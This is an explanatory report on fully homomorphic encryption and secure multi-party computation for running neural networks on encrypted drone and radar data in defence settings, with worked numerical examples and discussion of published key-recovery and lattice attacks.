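# Encrypted neural inference and its robustness to degraded or spoofed sensor data in defence settings

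## What is encrypted inference, and why would armed forces want it?

Encrypted neural inference means running a trained neural network on data that the computer doing the work cannot read. The owner of the data encrypts it, sends it to another machine, and gets back an encrypted answer that only the holder of the right key can open. The best-known way of doing this is fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers. Its promise is a strong one. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, writes that unless someone cracks the cryptography, the computer running the program never gets "even a single bit of information" about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between. (HEIR is software from Google that converts ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data.)

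Encrypted inference appeals to armed forces because they collect much of their data on small machines and would like to process it on large ones, which they do not always own or fully trust. The technique is still young in this setting. The defence trade publication Resilience Media places homomorphic encryption for tactical AI "largely in the realm of deep tech".

### A network, a drone and a key

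A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. A drone's radar, for example, measures how strongly the scene below reflects at each distance, which produces a list of numbers, x. The network's first layer multiplies those numbers by stored constants, the *weights* W, and adds further constants b to give a new list, z = Wx + b. An *activation function* then changes each entry of z. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's result, using its own weights. Without activation functions, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single layer, which is why Njungle and Kinsy (2025), in *Activate Me!*, call them crucial, but they are difficult to compute under encryption.

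The last layer produces one score, or *logit*, for each possible answer. If "truck" gets 4.1, "tank" 2.3 and "empty road" −1.7, the system reports a truck. Setting the weights is called *training*, an earlier stage that takes more computation. Using the finished network on new data is called *inference*. The network does not check its input. It turns any list of numbers of the right length, whether from a real echo or static, into a list of scores, usually with one higher than the rest.

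Suppose the drone is too small to run the network and sends its radar data to a server owned by an ally or a commercial cloud company. Ordinary encryption protects the data on the radio link and on the server's disks. But the *DPRIVE* programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, explains that the server must decrypt the data before computing on it. The data reaches the processor "essentially as plain text", as Tom's Hardware puts it, so anyone who administers the server or has broken into it may be able to copy the data while the network runs.

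Encrypted inference closes that gap by dividing the data, the model and the secret key between different parties. *mmFHE* (Ahmed, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version, built for the short-range radars that monitor breathing and hand gestures. The sensor device is the *client*. It generates a public key for encrypting, a secret key for decrypting, and some auxiliary keys that the *server* needs for its calculations but that cannot decrypt anything. The client sends the server its encrypted data, the *ciphertext*, along with every key except the secret one. The server runs the model on the ciphertext and returns encrypted logits, which the client decrypts. The client holds the data and the secret key, and the server holds the model.

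The work can be divided in other ways. In *PRICE* (2026), a system for classifying images, a trusted computer near the camera extracts features from the raw picture and holds the secret key, while the cloud computes only the final layer. Njungle and Kinsy describe a cloud that holds both the data and the model in encrypted form.

Where to keep the secret key matters more for a drone than for a hospital. Ahmed and colleagues trust the device that holds the key, which is reasonable for a radar on a bedroom wall but much less so for an aircraft that may come down behind enemy lines. A captor who extracted the key could decrypt every recorded ciphertext encrypted under the matching public key. One remedy is to keep the secret key at a command post and put only the public key on the drone, which is all it needs for encryption. Only the command post, not the drone, can then read the answers.

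Cryptographers have two standard assumptions about how far to trust the server. A *semi-honest* party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. For example, the ally's server might run the right network while its staff keep copies of everything and study them. A *malicious* party may depart from the procedure. It might run a different network, or skip the work and send back a made-up result, which it can encrypt because it has the public key. The command post would then decrypt "empty road" and be unable to tell from the ciphertext that the server had never run the network.

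Ahmed and colleagues assume a semi-honest cloud and state that their system does not protect against a malicious one. It also does not hide the number and size of the messages, the client's network identity, or when and how often the sensor operates. These leaks are small in a home, but they could let an ally's technicians, or a spy among them, learn when the drone flies and perhaps when it has found something worth looking at.

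### The military case

The most obvious motive is secrecy. Military data are often classified, as Njungle and Kinsy note, and so are the answers an AI system produces from them. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. It also recommends encrypting data during processing as well as in storage and transit, but warns that the computation required may limit some privacy techniques.

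Raw sensor data also reveal more than the task requires. Ahmed and colleagues took a public set of radar recordings of 12 people making hand gestures, which had not been collected to identify people, and trained a simple classifier to tell who was gesturing. It was right 99.9% of the time within a session, and 78.6% of the time on types of gesture that were not in its training data. A military radar stream would plausibly also contain information the task doesn't need, such as the aircraft's motion or the radar's limits, and a cloud operator with readable data could try to extract it.

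A second reason is to work with allies. Coalition partners could build better systems from pooled data, but Intracom Defense's *PADR 2019 PRIVILEGE Project Final Review Completion* calls unrestricted sharing of sensitive data between military partners "currently unthinkable", even on small exercises. Intracom, a Greek company, was a partner in *PRIVILEGE* (2023), an EU-funded project that tried encrypted collaboration on radio-signal classification, network logs and video for unmanned vehicles. The project dealt mainly with training, so it is better evidence of the need than of encrypted inference in use. Duality, which sells privacy technology, markets it for the same need in *Secure Fire Coordination for Allied Coalitions*, a demonstration in which partners analyse sonar and other data without exposing it.

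Some of these problems are administrative, and cryptography will not solve them. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a study from the European technology industry's trade association, found that multinational programmes handling data marked RESTRICTED face fragmented rules on cloud hosting, accreditation and encryption, which cause repeated compliance work and delays. As an immediate remedy, it proposes that governments recognise each other's accredited systems. An ally that forbids sending RESTRICTED data to a foreign server may well still forbid it when the data are encrypted.

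Armed forces may also want encrypted inference to protect equipment that could be captured, where the secret is the model rather than the data. In July 2024 the US Army chose the Maryland company Enveil for Project Linchpin, its pipeline for building and delivering AI models. Enveil's chief executive told Inside Defense, in *Maryland data privacy company chosen to provide secure AI capabilities for Army* (2024), that the Army could take a sensitive model, encrypt it and "park it out on the back of that truck on a sensor platform", where data from the surroundings would stream past it. Anyone who seized the truck would get an encrypted model. Enveil's announcement (2024) says the results stay encrypted as well, so the truck's crew cannot read them without either the key, which a captor might also get, or a link to someone who has it. These are a seller's claims about what its product will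 do, and they should carry less weight than a field test.

Capture is a real risk. Euromaidan Press, in *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, reports that Russian forces took apart a US-made Hornet strike drone and reverse-engineered its hardware, but not the software that makes it effective. A sponsored article from the U.S. Naval Institute suggests defences less demanding than homomorphic encryption: anti-tamper measures together with "disaggregation", in which each unmanned vehicle carries only part of the classified algorithms and sends its piece of the analysis to a central location, which also requires a working link.

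The last motive is the limited computing power available to front-line units. In *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025), an Army project manager says that AI at the strategic level has almost no limits on storage and computing, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story." The natural response is to send the work elsewhere. But Heininger adds that network resources also vary with the tactical environment, which weakens the argument for offloading because the unit with the smallest computer may also have the worst connection.

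### Computing on board instead

A simple alternative to encrypted inference is to run the network on the drone and send nothing, so that no server sees the data and an enemy has no link to jam. Russia seems to have done this in response to electronic warfare. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run the AI but no communication parts that would let an operator control the drone. Versions may differ, since the trade site CUAS Hub reports that a pilot can also fly the V2U by video. The site also reports that the computer is built around an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a commercial product, and that the drone appears to navigate by comparing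 camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, because satellite navigation near the front is so often jammed or spoofed.

On-board computing is a serious competitor to encrypted inference and is already in use on aircraft. Ahmed and colleagues object that keeping all computation on the device significantly limits what a sensor can do, and this must be true for very large models. On-board computing also puts the whole model inside an aircraft that the enemy may recover. The case for encryption looks strongest where the model is too big for the platform, too secret to risk on it, or owned by someone who will not share it. A small network on a commercial chip may be enough for spotting vehicles on a road.

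### What encryption protects, and what an enemy attacks

"Secure" can mean several things, and claims about encrypted systems often slide from one to another. Four properties need keeping apart.

*Confidentiality* is about who can read the data. Encrypted inference is meant to prevent the cloud company's staff from seeing the drone's radar picture or the answer. The guarantee assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. For CKKS, the form of FHE most used with neural networks, the problem is to recover hidden values from equations containing small random errors. Cryptographers believe this is too hard even for quantum computers, but such beliefs can change. *Post-post-quantum encryption?* (DiMolfetta and Dille, 2026) reports research from Anthropic that raises questions about some algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, though the findings are theoretical and do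 not threaten current systems.

*Integrity* means that nobody and nothing has altered the data. The server must calculate with the numbers the radar measured, and the logits must come from the agreed network. FHE by itself guarantees neither, and in one respect it makes tampering easier. Anyone who obtains the ciphertexts can add to and multiply them just as the server does, and so change the contents without reading them. The NSA guidance recommends digital signatures against tampering. A signature can protect a message on its way to the server, but it cannot show that the server then did the calculation correctly.

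*Availability* means that an answer arrives in time to be useful. If the drone must turn within ten seconds, a reply that takes a minute is useless.

Here, *authenticity* means that a sensor reading reflects the world. Cryptographers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean that a message came from its claimed sender. The difference matters because a working radar can measure, encrypt and sign a false echo from an enemy transmitter. Similarly, the NSA guidance notes that content credentials, which are signed records of where a media file came from, do not by themselves establish that the content is true.

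Three problems can affect these properties. *Jamming* is transmitting interference so that a receiver or sensor loses the intended signal. *Corruption* is damage to the data values from noise, a failing component or deliberate tampering. *Spoofing* is feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. *The Internet of Things* (2018), a survey of networks in which many devices report to a central processor, similarly distinguishes jamming, which stops the devices from communicating, from falsification, which manipulates the data they send. Some of the defences it describes against false data need a majority of honest devices, so a drone operating alone could not use them.

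Encryption was designed to protect confidentiality. Jamming, corruption and spoofing mostly attack the other three properties, so the question is whether encrypting inference increases a system's exposure to them, reduces it or leaves it unchanged.

The effect of a fault or attack may depend on where it starts. An enemy can drown out or forge the radar echo before it reaches the sensor. An overheating receiver or malicious software on the drone can change the reading. Messages can also be lost or damaged on the link to the server. A jammer aimed at that link prevents an answer from coming back, but the same jammer aimed at the radar may lead to a prompt and confident answer computed from noise.

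The drone encrypts each sensor reading before transmitting it, so any fault in the signal or the reading is encrypted too. An engineer at an ordinary server might notice a radar picture full of static and discard it, but an engineer at a server that receives only encrypted data can't see the picture.

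## How can a network compute on data that stays encrypted?

A server can process a radar image without decrypting it because some forms of encryption allow arithmetic on encrypted data. In CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, adding two ciphertexts produces a ciphertext that decrypts to the sum of the original numbers, and multiplying them produces one that decrypts to their product, with a small error each time. Most of a network layer consists of sums and products, so the server can compute most of it without decrypting the data.

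### Hiding a number behind a small error

Given enough equations like 3s + 5t = 21, a computer can quickly find the unknowns, even when there are thousands of them. If every right-hand side contains a small random error, the usual method fails because it combines equations repeatedly, and the errors grow until they swamp the answer. Finding the unknowns despite these errors is the *learning with errors* problem.

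CKKS relies on a more structured version, *ring learning with errors* (RLWE), which replaces single numbers with polynomials because they make the scheme more efficient. Each polynomial has N whole-number coefficients, where N is a power of two. The relation is

b = a·s + e (mod Q)

Here a is a random public polynomial, s is the secret key, and e is a polynomial with small random coefficients. "Mod Q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing each coefficient by a large number Q, the *modulus*. The assumption is that no feasible computation can distinguish the pair (a, b) from two polynomials chosen completely at random.

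That makes b a good mask. A message added to b looks random, but someone who knows s can subtract a·s to recover the message plus the small error e. CKKS never removes this error. The scheme treats it like ordinary rounding error and is designed to keep it in the last digits.

The public key is the pair (−a·s + e, a), a noisy encryption of zero. To encrypt a reading without using s, the drone multiplies both halves by a fresh random polynomial u, adds new small errors, and adds the message to the first half.

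### Many readings in one ciphertext

Radar readings are decimals, while the coefficients have to be whole numbers. CKKS therefore multiplies by a *scaling factor*, Δ, and rounds. It also packs N/2 readings into each polynomial by choosing one whose values at N/2 fixed points match the readings. (The points are complex numbers, and the calculation is an inverse Fourier transform.)

With N = 4 and Δ = 100, the readings 0.5 and 0.3 become 40 + 7X − 7X³. Evaluating that polynomial at the two points and dividing by 100 gives 0.499 and 0.301. Rounding causes the difference, and a larger Δ would shrink it.

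Real systems use a much larger N. At N = 32,768, one ciphertext has 16,384 *slots* for readings, and a single addition or multiplication acts on all of them. Ahmed and colleagues can fit a radar's entire range profile, the echo strength at every distance, into one ciphertext. *SoK*, a survey of neural networks under homomorphic encryption (Podschwadt, Takabi and Hu, 2021), points out that an operation takes the same amount of computation however many slots are full. Processing a few readings from a drone therefore takes as much computation as processing 16,384.

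A neuron has to add numbers that packing places in different slots, but the arithmetic works only within each slot. *Rotation* solves this by shifting values between slots. In the small example, replacing X with X⁵ and applying the ring's rule that X⁴ = −1 turns the polynomial into 40 − 7X + 7X³. This decodes to 0.301 and 0.499, so the two readings have changed places. To add up 1,024 slots, the server rotates and adds ten times, doubling the number of values in each sum at every step. The client must supply a separate auxiliary key for each rotation distance.

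### One neuron, worked through

An example neuron has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, with weights 0.8 and −0.4, and a constant of 0.1. Its activation function squares the sum of the weighted inputs and the constant. In ordinary arithmetic, that sum is 0.38 and the output is 0.1444.

To make the encrypted version easy to follow, let each polynomial be a single number, with secret key s = 3 and Δ = 100. This is insecure, because an attacker could quickly try every small key, but the algebra is the same as in CKKS. A ciphertext is a pair (c₀, c₁), which is decrypted by computing c₀ + c₁·s and taking the remainder after division by the modulus. The modulus starts at 10,000,000, so at first the result is just the last seven digits of the sum.

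| Step | Ciphertext | Decrypts to | Scale | Modulus | Levels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt x₁ | (7,345,130, 4,218,307) | 51 | 100 | 10,000,000 | 2 |
| Encrypt x₂ | (4,747,145, 1,750,962) | 31 | 100 | 10,000,000 | 2 |
| Weigh, add, add constant | (7,725,600, 7,426,080) | 3,840 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 2 |
| Rescale | (77,256, 74,261) | 39 | 100 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Square | (22,121, 59,800) | 1,521 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
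| Rescale | (221, 598) | 15 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |

The inputs become 50 and 30 when encoded, and encryption adds an error of 1 to each. The weights are also scaled by 100, to 80 and −40, so multiplying the inputs by the weights raises the scale to 100 × 100. The server must therefore encode the constant 0.1 as 1,000 before adding it.

*Rescaling* brings the scale back down. The server divides both halves of the ciphertext by 100 and rounds, which also divides the modulus by 100. Without this step, each squaring would also square the scale, which would soon exceed the modulus.

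Squaring takes an extra step because multiplying (c₀ + c₁·s) by itself produces a term in s², so the result has three parts instead of two. The server reduces it to two parts again using a *relinearisation key*, an encryption of s² under s that the client has already supplied. The example leaves out the noise that this key would add.

The client decrypts by computing 221 + 598 × 3 = 2,015 and keeping the remainder, 15, then divides by 100 to get 0.15. The correct answer is 0.1444. Real systems use a Δ with many more digits, so their errors are smaller.

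### Running out of levels

The neuron used two levels, one for the weights and one for the square, and has none left. A computation's *multiplicative depth* is the number of multiplications it performs in sequence, not counting additions or rotations. The client has to choose a modulus large enough for the whole network before encrypting anything. This modulus is a product Q = q₀·q₁·…·q_ℓ, and each rescaling removes one factor. Cryptographers call this the *modulus chain*.

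Computing x⁸ takes three successive squarings, so a layer with an eighth-degree activation needs at least four levels, including one for its weights, and ten such layers need at least forty. More levels require a longer chain of moduli and therefore a larger Q, which makes the RLWE problem easier to solve if N stays fixed. The designer then has to raise N, which makes every ciphertext bigger and every operation slower.

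*Bootstrapping* refreshes a ciphertext so that computation can continue beyond the fixed number of levels. To refresh the last pair in the table, (221, 598), the server first sets its modulus back to 10,000,000. The pair then decrypts to 2,015, because the larger modulus no longer discards the multiples of 1,000 that the small one did. The server removes these multiples under encryption, using a polynomial that approximates the remainder after division by 1,000. Evaluating the polynomial also uses up levels, so a refreshed ciphertext has fewer than a new one.

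Many designers avoid bootstrapping because it takes so much computation. Ahmed and colleagues fit their radar pipelines into a fixed number of levels. Podschwadt and colleagues describe several earlier systems in which the client resets the noise partway through instead. This requires extra round trips, which would be awkward over a radio link the enemy is trying to jam.

### Why ReLU has to go

An ordinary program computes ReLU by checking whether a number is negative. A server working on encrypted data can't make that check, and it can't build ReLU from the additions and multiplications it can perform. Those operations produce only polynomials, and a polynomial that is zero for every negative number, as ReLU is, must be zero for positive numbers too.

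Comparison fails for a similar reason, because the answer to "is x greater than y?" jumps from 0 to 1, while polynomials change smoothly. *Argmax*, which picks the largest of several scores, is a series of comparisons. This hardly matters at the end of a network, since the client can decrypt the logits and find the largest itself. It matters more in the middle of a radar pipeline, where ordinary software would pick the distance with the strongest echo. Ahmed and colleagues replace that choice with a smooth weighting that processes every distance in the same way.

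The usual remedy for ReLU is a *polynomial activation*, a polynomial that stays close to the original function over a chosen interval. Between −1 and 1, for instance,

ReLU(x) ≈ 0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x²

is never off by more than about 0.094. A higher degree gives a closer fit but costs more levels. Outside the interval the formula goes badly wrong. At x = 10 it gives 52 instead of 10, which becomes a real danger when sensor readings are corrupted.

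Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, write the encrypted network's output as the original output plus two errors: one from the polynomials, which is the same every time for a given input, and a random one from encryption. They prove that smooth activation functions such as GELU, a rounded relative of ReLU, produce asymptotically smaller polynomial errors than ReLU, which is hard to approximate with polynomials because of its sharp corner at zero. A designer who can choose the network should therefore probably start with a smooth function.

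Another approach is to train the network with polynomials from the start. CryptoNets, one of the first encrypted networks, used squaring, as in the worked example. Podschwadt and colleagues describe a later version that rescales the values before each activation to keep training stable. Most of the networks they survey also replace max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, with some form of average.

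### Exact integers and lookup tables

Two older schemes, BGV and BFV, compute on whole numbers, return exact answers and also support packing. On the example neuron, exact arithmetic would give 14,440,000 at a scale of 100,000,000, which is 0.1444 with no error. These schemes have no direct equivalent of CKKS rescaling to shrink the encoded value, so a second layer of the same kind would raise the scale to 10²⁰ and a third to 10⁴⁴. They suit shallow networks whose weights and inputs are small integers. Podschwadt and colleagues name the limited range of numbers as a weakness of CryptoNets and two of its successors.

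TFHE works on single bits or small integers and bootstraps quickly. It can apply a lookup table during bootstrapping. For a four-bit number, a sixteen-entry table can hold the exact ReLU of every possible value, so the network needs no polynomial approximation. Lookup tables also make comparisons and max pooling possible. Podschwadt and colleagues report that a TFHE system called SHE implemented ReLU and max pooling, but that TFHE does not support packing and is not very fast at multiplying matrices. TFHE suits small networks with low-precision values and many comparisons, whereas CKKS suits large networks dominated by matrix arithmetic on real numbers.

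*SoK* (Guan, 2026), a survey of more than 125 works on encrypted computing, divides systems into those that handle one value at a time, those that handle many at once, and hybrids of the two. It finds that they differ in usefulness and speed. CKKS is the natural first choice for a radar network because such a network mostly does matrix arithmetic on long lists of decimals.

### What the proof covers

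Ahmed and colleagues prove that a semi-honest cloud learns nothing about the content of the sensor stream if RLWE is hard. The standard argument for this kind of encryption starts with the public key. If RLWE is hard, nobody can tell the key from a pair of random polynomials, so the argument treats it as random. Encryption multiplies the key by the secret polynomial u and adds small errors, which creates another RLWE problem with u as the unknown. The result therefore also looks random, and adding the message to it hides the message. Anyone who could extract information from the ciphertext could use the same method to solve RLWE.

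The relinearisation key requires a further security assumption, because it encrypts a function of the secret key under that secret key. Cryptographers generally accept that this is safe, but nobody has shown that its security follows from RLWE.

The server's timing also reveals nothing about the scene. The server cannot branch on encrypted values, so it performs the same operations whether the scene contains one truck, ten or none. This also means it can never save time by skipping empty ground.

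The proof also assumes that the server never sees a decrypted result.

### When allies share the answers

That last assumption is reasonable for a patient who sends heart data to a cloud and keeps the answer, but military partners are likely to break it. If an ally runs the network, and the command post decrypts the logits and sends them back so that both can act on them, the ally holds both the ciphertext and its decryption.

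Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021) that for CKKS this can be enough to recover the secret key. The worked example shows why. The server holds (221, 598) and learns that the answer was 0.15, or 15 before scaling. It can therefore write

221 + 598·s = 15 (mod 1,000)

This equation has two solutions, 3 and 503, and since secret keys are small, the key must be 3. Real polynomials have thousands of unknowns, but they also give thousands of equations with no unknown error. RLWE's security comes entirely from the error, and CKKS reveals the error along with the answer because it treats the two as one number.

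The attacker doesn't need to tamper with anything. Li and Micciancio ran the attack successfully against the main software libraries of the time. The original security proof still holds, but it covers only attackers who never see a decrypted result. They proposed a stricter definition of security that gives the attacker access to decrypted results, and plain CKKS does not meet it.

The main countermeasure is for the client to add fresh random noise to each answer before sharing it, enough to hide the error from the encryption. In 2022 Li, Micciancio and two colleagues calculated how much noise is needed using differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much noise hides a given detail. The noise makes the answer less precise. It also has to match the actual error, and estimating that error turned out to be a weak point.

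In 2024, Qian Guo and colleagues attacked this defence in cases where the software had estimated the typical error instead of the worst possible one. When a server adds 100 ciphertexts with unrelated errors, the errors partly cancel, and the total error is about 10 times a single one. Adding 100 copies of the same ciphertext makes the error 100 times as large, so noise sized for the first case does not hide it. In experiments on OpenFHE, a widely used library, Guo and colleagues recovered the secret key from one shared result. The remedy is to size the noise for the worst possible error, which requires more noise and makes results less precise.

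In 2024 two groups, one led by Jung Hee Cheon, an inventor of CKKS, showed that the exact schemes BFV, BGV and TFHE can also leak their keys. Decryption in these schemes normally removes the error completely, but it occasionally fails, and a failure shows that the error has crossed a threshold. Choosing settings that make failures extremely rare prevents this leak but slows computation somewhat.

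A coalition is safest when it shares only what the mission requires. The word "truck" gives an attacker far less to work with than a list of logits to eight decimal places, though even a label depends slightly on the hidden error when two scores are nearly tied. Noise cannot protect information that is part of the answer. Ahmed and colleagues count whatever the client decrypts as disclosed, and note that a decrypted breathing waveform could still help identify the person it came from.

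### New attacks on the underlying problem

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered using AI, for certain structured lattice problems, the family that includes RLWE. (A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions.) CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, says the attack covers some versions of RLWE. For a fixed number of polynomial components, the attack's running time grows like n^(log n), where n is the length of each polynomial, which is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected.

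The attack is far from practical. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the US post-quantum standards. The same research found no better attack using conventional computers on any mainstream lattice system. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) gives a similar assessment. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, co-founded the encryption vendor Duality, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

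Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, was more pessimistic about the theory. Writing before the paper was out and assuming its result was correct, he concluded that RLWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He later added, in a qualification that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the computation required also rises exponentially with the number of components, so a great deal depends on whether anyone can improve that scaling.

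These reassuring assessments cover the standards for protecting messages and signatures, and may not apply to encrypted inference. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack has an advantage only for extremely long polynomials in one family of rings, and that the standards use lengths of 256 to 1,024. CKKS uses the same family of rings, often with lengths in the tens of thousands. Neither Ryan nor CIRG estimates how much computation the attack would need at that size.

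A separate line of attack uses conventional computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes an attack on RLWE with secret keys made only of zeros and ones, then extends the method to other keys. ChatGPT wrote the derivation, prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The result depends on a theorem from other recent papers, and the paper does not claim a practical attack.

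The weaknesses that caused the most alarm that week appear to be a different issue. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the flaws do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The statement does not mention RLWE or homomorphic encryption.

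Past attacks give some reason for caution about both the assumptions and the schemes built on them. Some early encrypted networks used YASHE, a scheme based on a different lattice problem, and Podschwadt and colleagues note that researchers later found it vulnerable. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to break eight published cryptographic constructions, several of them lattice-based. In every case the flaw was in the construction, not in the hard problem it relied on. One scheme's accept-or-reject response leaked information about its decryption noise, much as shared answers do in CKKS.

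CIRG advises designers to choose the highest security level that each application can support and to make individual schemes quick to replace. Replacing a scheme would protect only future flights, because an enemy who had recorded a drone's old ciphertexts could keep them until someone found a better attack.

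## How do secret sharing and secure hardware differ from homomorphic encryption?

Homomorphic encryption lets one untrusted server do all the computation, and the data stays secret as long as a mathematical problem remains hard to solve. *Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) instead divides the data among several machines so that none of them sees the whole, which protects it as long as the machines don't combine their shares. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) decrypts the data inside an isolated area of a processor and relies on the chip to block outside access.

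### Splitting a number in two

Suppose a drone has a radar reading of 7, and two allies each run a server. The drone picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 83, and sends it to server A. It sends 24 to server B, because 83 + 24 = 107 and the scheme keeps only the last two digits, leaving 7. The two numbers are *shares* of the reading. Server B's 24 is consistent with every possible reading, so no computer, not even a quantum one, could extract any information about the reading from it. The drone still has to encrypt each share in transit, since an enemy who intercepted both could add them to recover the reading.

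A and B can add hidden numbers without communicating. If the drone splits a second value, 6, into 35 and 71, then A adds its two shares to get 18 (the last two digits of 118) and B adds its own to get 95. These results add up to 113, and the last two digits, 13, are the sum of the two hidden values.

Multiplication is harder because computing the product of 7 and 6 requires multiplying A's shares by B's. The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, is to prepare a *triple* in advance, consisting of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Each server gets a share of each but never learns their values.

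| Value | Server A | Server B | Together (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 83 | 24 | 7 |
| y | 35 | 71 | 6 |
| a | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| b | 91 | 18 | 9 |
| c = a·b | 33 | 75 | 8 |
| d = x − a | 33 | 62 | 95 |
| e = y − b | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| x·y | 43 | 99 | 42 |

The servers tell each other their shares of d and e, so both learn 95 and 97. This gives away nothing about x and y, because a and b are random. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

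x·y = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

Each server works out the first three terms from its own shares, and A also adds d·e. A gets 22,743 and B gets 7,799. Each keeps only the last two digits, so their shares are 43 and 99. These add up to 142, which becomes 42 when again only the last two digits are kept.

Each triple can safely be used only once. If the servers used the same a to hide a second reading, they could subtract one published d from the other and learn the difference between the two readings. A trusted command post could generate the triples. The servers can also generate them together using homomorphic encryption, but then secrecy again depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

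Every multiplication needs an exchange of messages between the servers. They can combine a whole layer's multiplications into one exchange, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. Over a geostationary satellite link, with a round trip of about 0.6 seconds, a hundred exchanges take about a minute however fast the computers are. Between two servers in the same city, a hundred exchanges take a fraction of a second.

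*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) lists a drawback of interactive protocols: the client must stay online during the computation. This is true when the drone is one of the computing parties. With two outside servers, the drone can send its shares and go offline until the answer is ready. The data then stays private only if the two server operators do not combine their shares. If they did, they could read everything, and the drone's owner would have no way of knowing.

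### An exact ReLU

Shares hide a number's sign as well as its size, so neither server can apply ReLU alone. One solution is a *garbled circuit*, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s. It lets two machines compute any function without seeing each other's inputs.

The first machine, the garbler, writes the function as a circuit of logic gates. For each wire it picks two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate it makes a table with four entries, one for each combination of inputs. Each entry contains the correct output label, encrypted under the two matching input labels. The garbler shuffles the entries and sends the tables to the second machine, the evaluator. The evaluator has one label for each input wire, so it can decrypt one entry per table. This gives it the label for the gate's output, but not whether the label means 0 or 1. It repeats this for each gate until the end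 of the circuit.

The evaluator also needs labels for its own input bits, but asking the garbler for them directly would reveal the bits. With *oblivious transfer*, the garbler offers both labels for each bit, and the evaluator receives the one it needs without learning the other or revealing its choice.

For ReLU, the circuit adds the two shares, checks the sign, keeps the value or replaces it with zero, then subtracts a fresh random number to split the result into two shares again. This computes ReLU exactly, without a polynomial approximation that holds only over a limited range. Numbers can still grow too large. If 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers in the two-digit example, then 45 + 10 comes out as −45, and ReLU turns it into zero. Real systems use 32 or 64 bits, which makes this much less likely.

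Garbled circuits require sending a lot of data. With a common construction, each AND gate takes 32 bytes, and a 32-bit ReLU needs roughly a hundred of them, or about 3 kilobytes. A network that computes a million ReLUs per image would therefore need about 3 gigabytes of tables, which would take 40 minutes to send at 10 megabits per second. Many newer protocols build the comparison from oblivious transfer instead, which reduces the traffic but requires more exchanges between the parties.

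### Combining the two

FHE handles a network's linear layers well but ReLU poorly, while garbled circuits can compute ReLU but would be impractically large for matrix arithmetic. GAZELLE, a 2018 system, therefore combines them. The client encrypts its data, and the server applies the linear layer under encryption, subtracts a random mask and sends the result back. The client decrypts the result to get one share, and the server keeps the mask as the other. A garbled circuit then computes ReLU on the shares, and the client encrypts again for the next layer. Because every layer starts with a fresh ciphertext, the system never needs bootstrapping.

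DELPHI (2020) moved the homomorphic computation to a stage before the input exists. The client picks a random r and sends it encrypted. The server picks a random s and returns an encryption of Wr − s, where W is the layer's weights, and the client decrypts and stores the result. Later, when a real input x arrives, the client sends x − r and the server computes W(x − r) + s. Adding the client's stored Wr − s gives Wx, so the two machines already hold shares of the layer's output. For a 32-layer image network, DELPHI reported that the work after the input arrives took 3.8 seconds and 60 megabytes of traffic, compared with about 82 seconds and 560 megabytes for GAZELLE.

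This could suit a drone, which could do the heavy preparation over a cable at base. But each image uses up its own masks and garbled circuits, so at 3 gigabytes an image, a one-terabyte drive would hold enough for about 330 images. The drone would also have to erase each r after use, since a captor with recordings of the traffic could otherwise recover the old inputs.

Hybrid systems have since run much larger models, but slowly. BumbleBee, a two-party system published in 2025, took about 14 minutes to generate one word fragment with a seven-billion-parameter language model on ordinary processors. It was still about three times faster than a leading system from the year before and used a tenth of the network traffic. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, put cryptographic MPC at thousands of times slower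 than unencrypted inference. A radar network is far smaller than a language model, so inference would take less time, but the parties would still have to exchange data between layers.

Hybrids also give a dishonest client more ways to attack the model. The client holds a share of the values at every layer, and if it adds 5 to its share, the hidden value rises by 5. By trying many such changes and watching the output, it can work out the model's weights layer by layer. Xue and colleagues cite resistance to such attacks as an advantage of FHE, where the client sees only the final answer. An owner worried that a captured drone could be used to steal a secret model should therefore be wary of a hybrid built for semi-honest parties.

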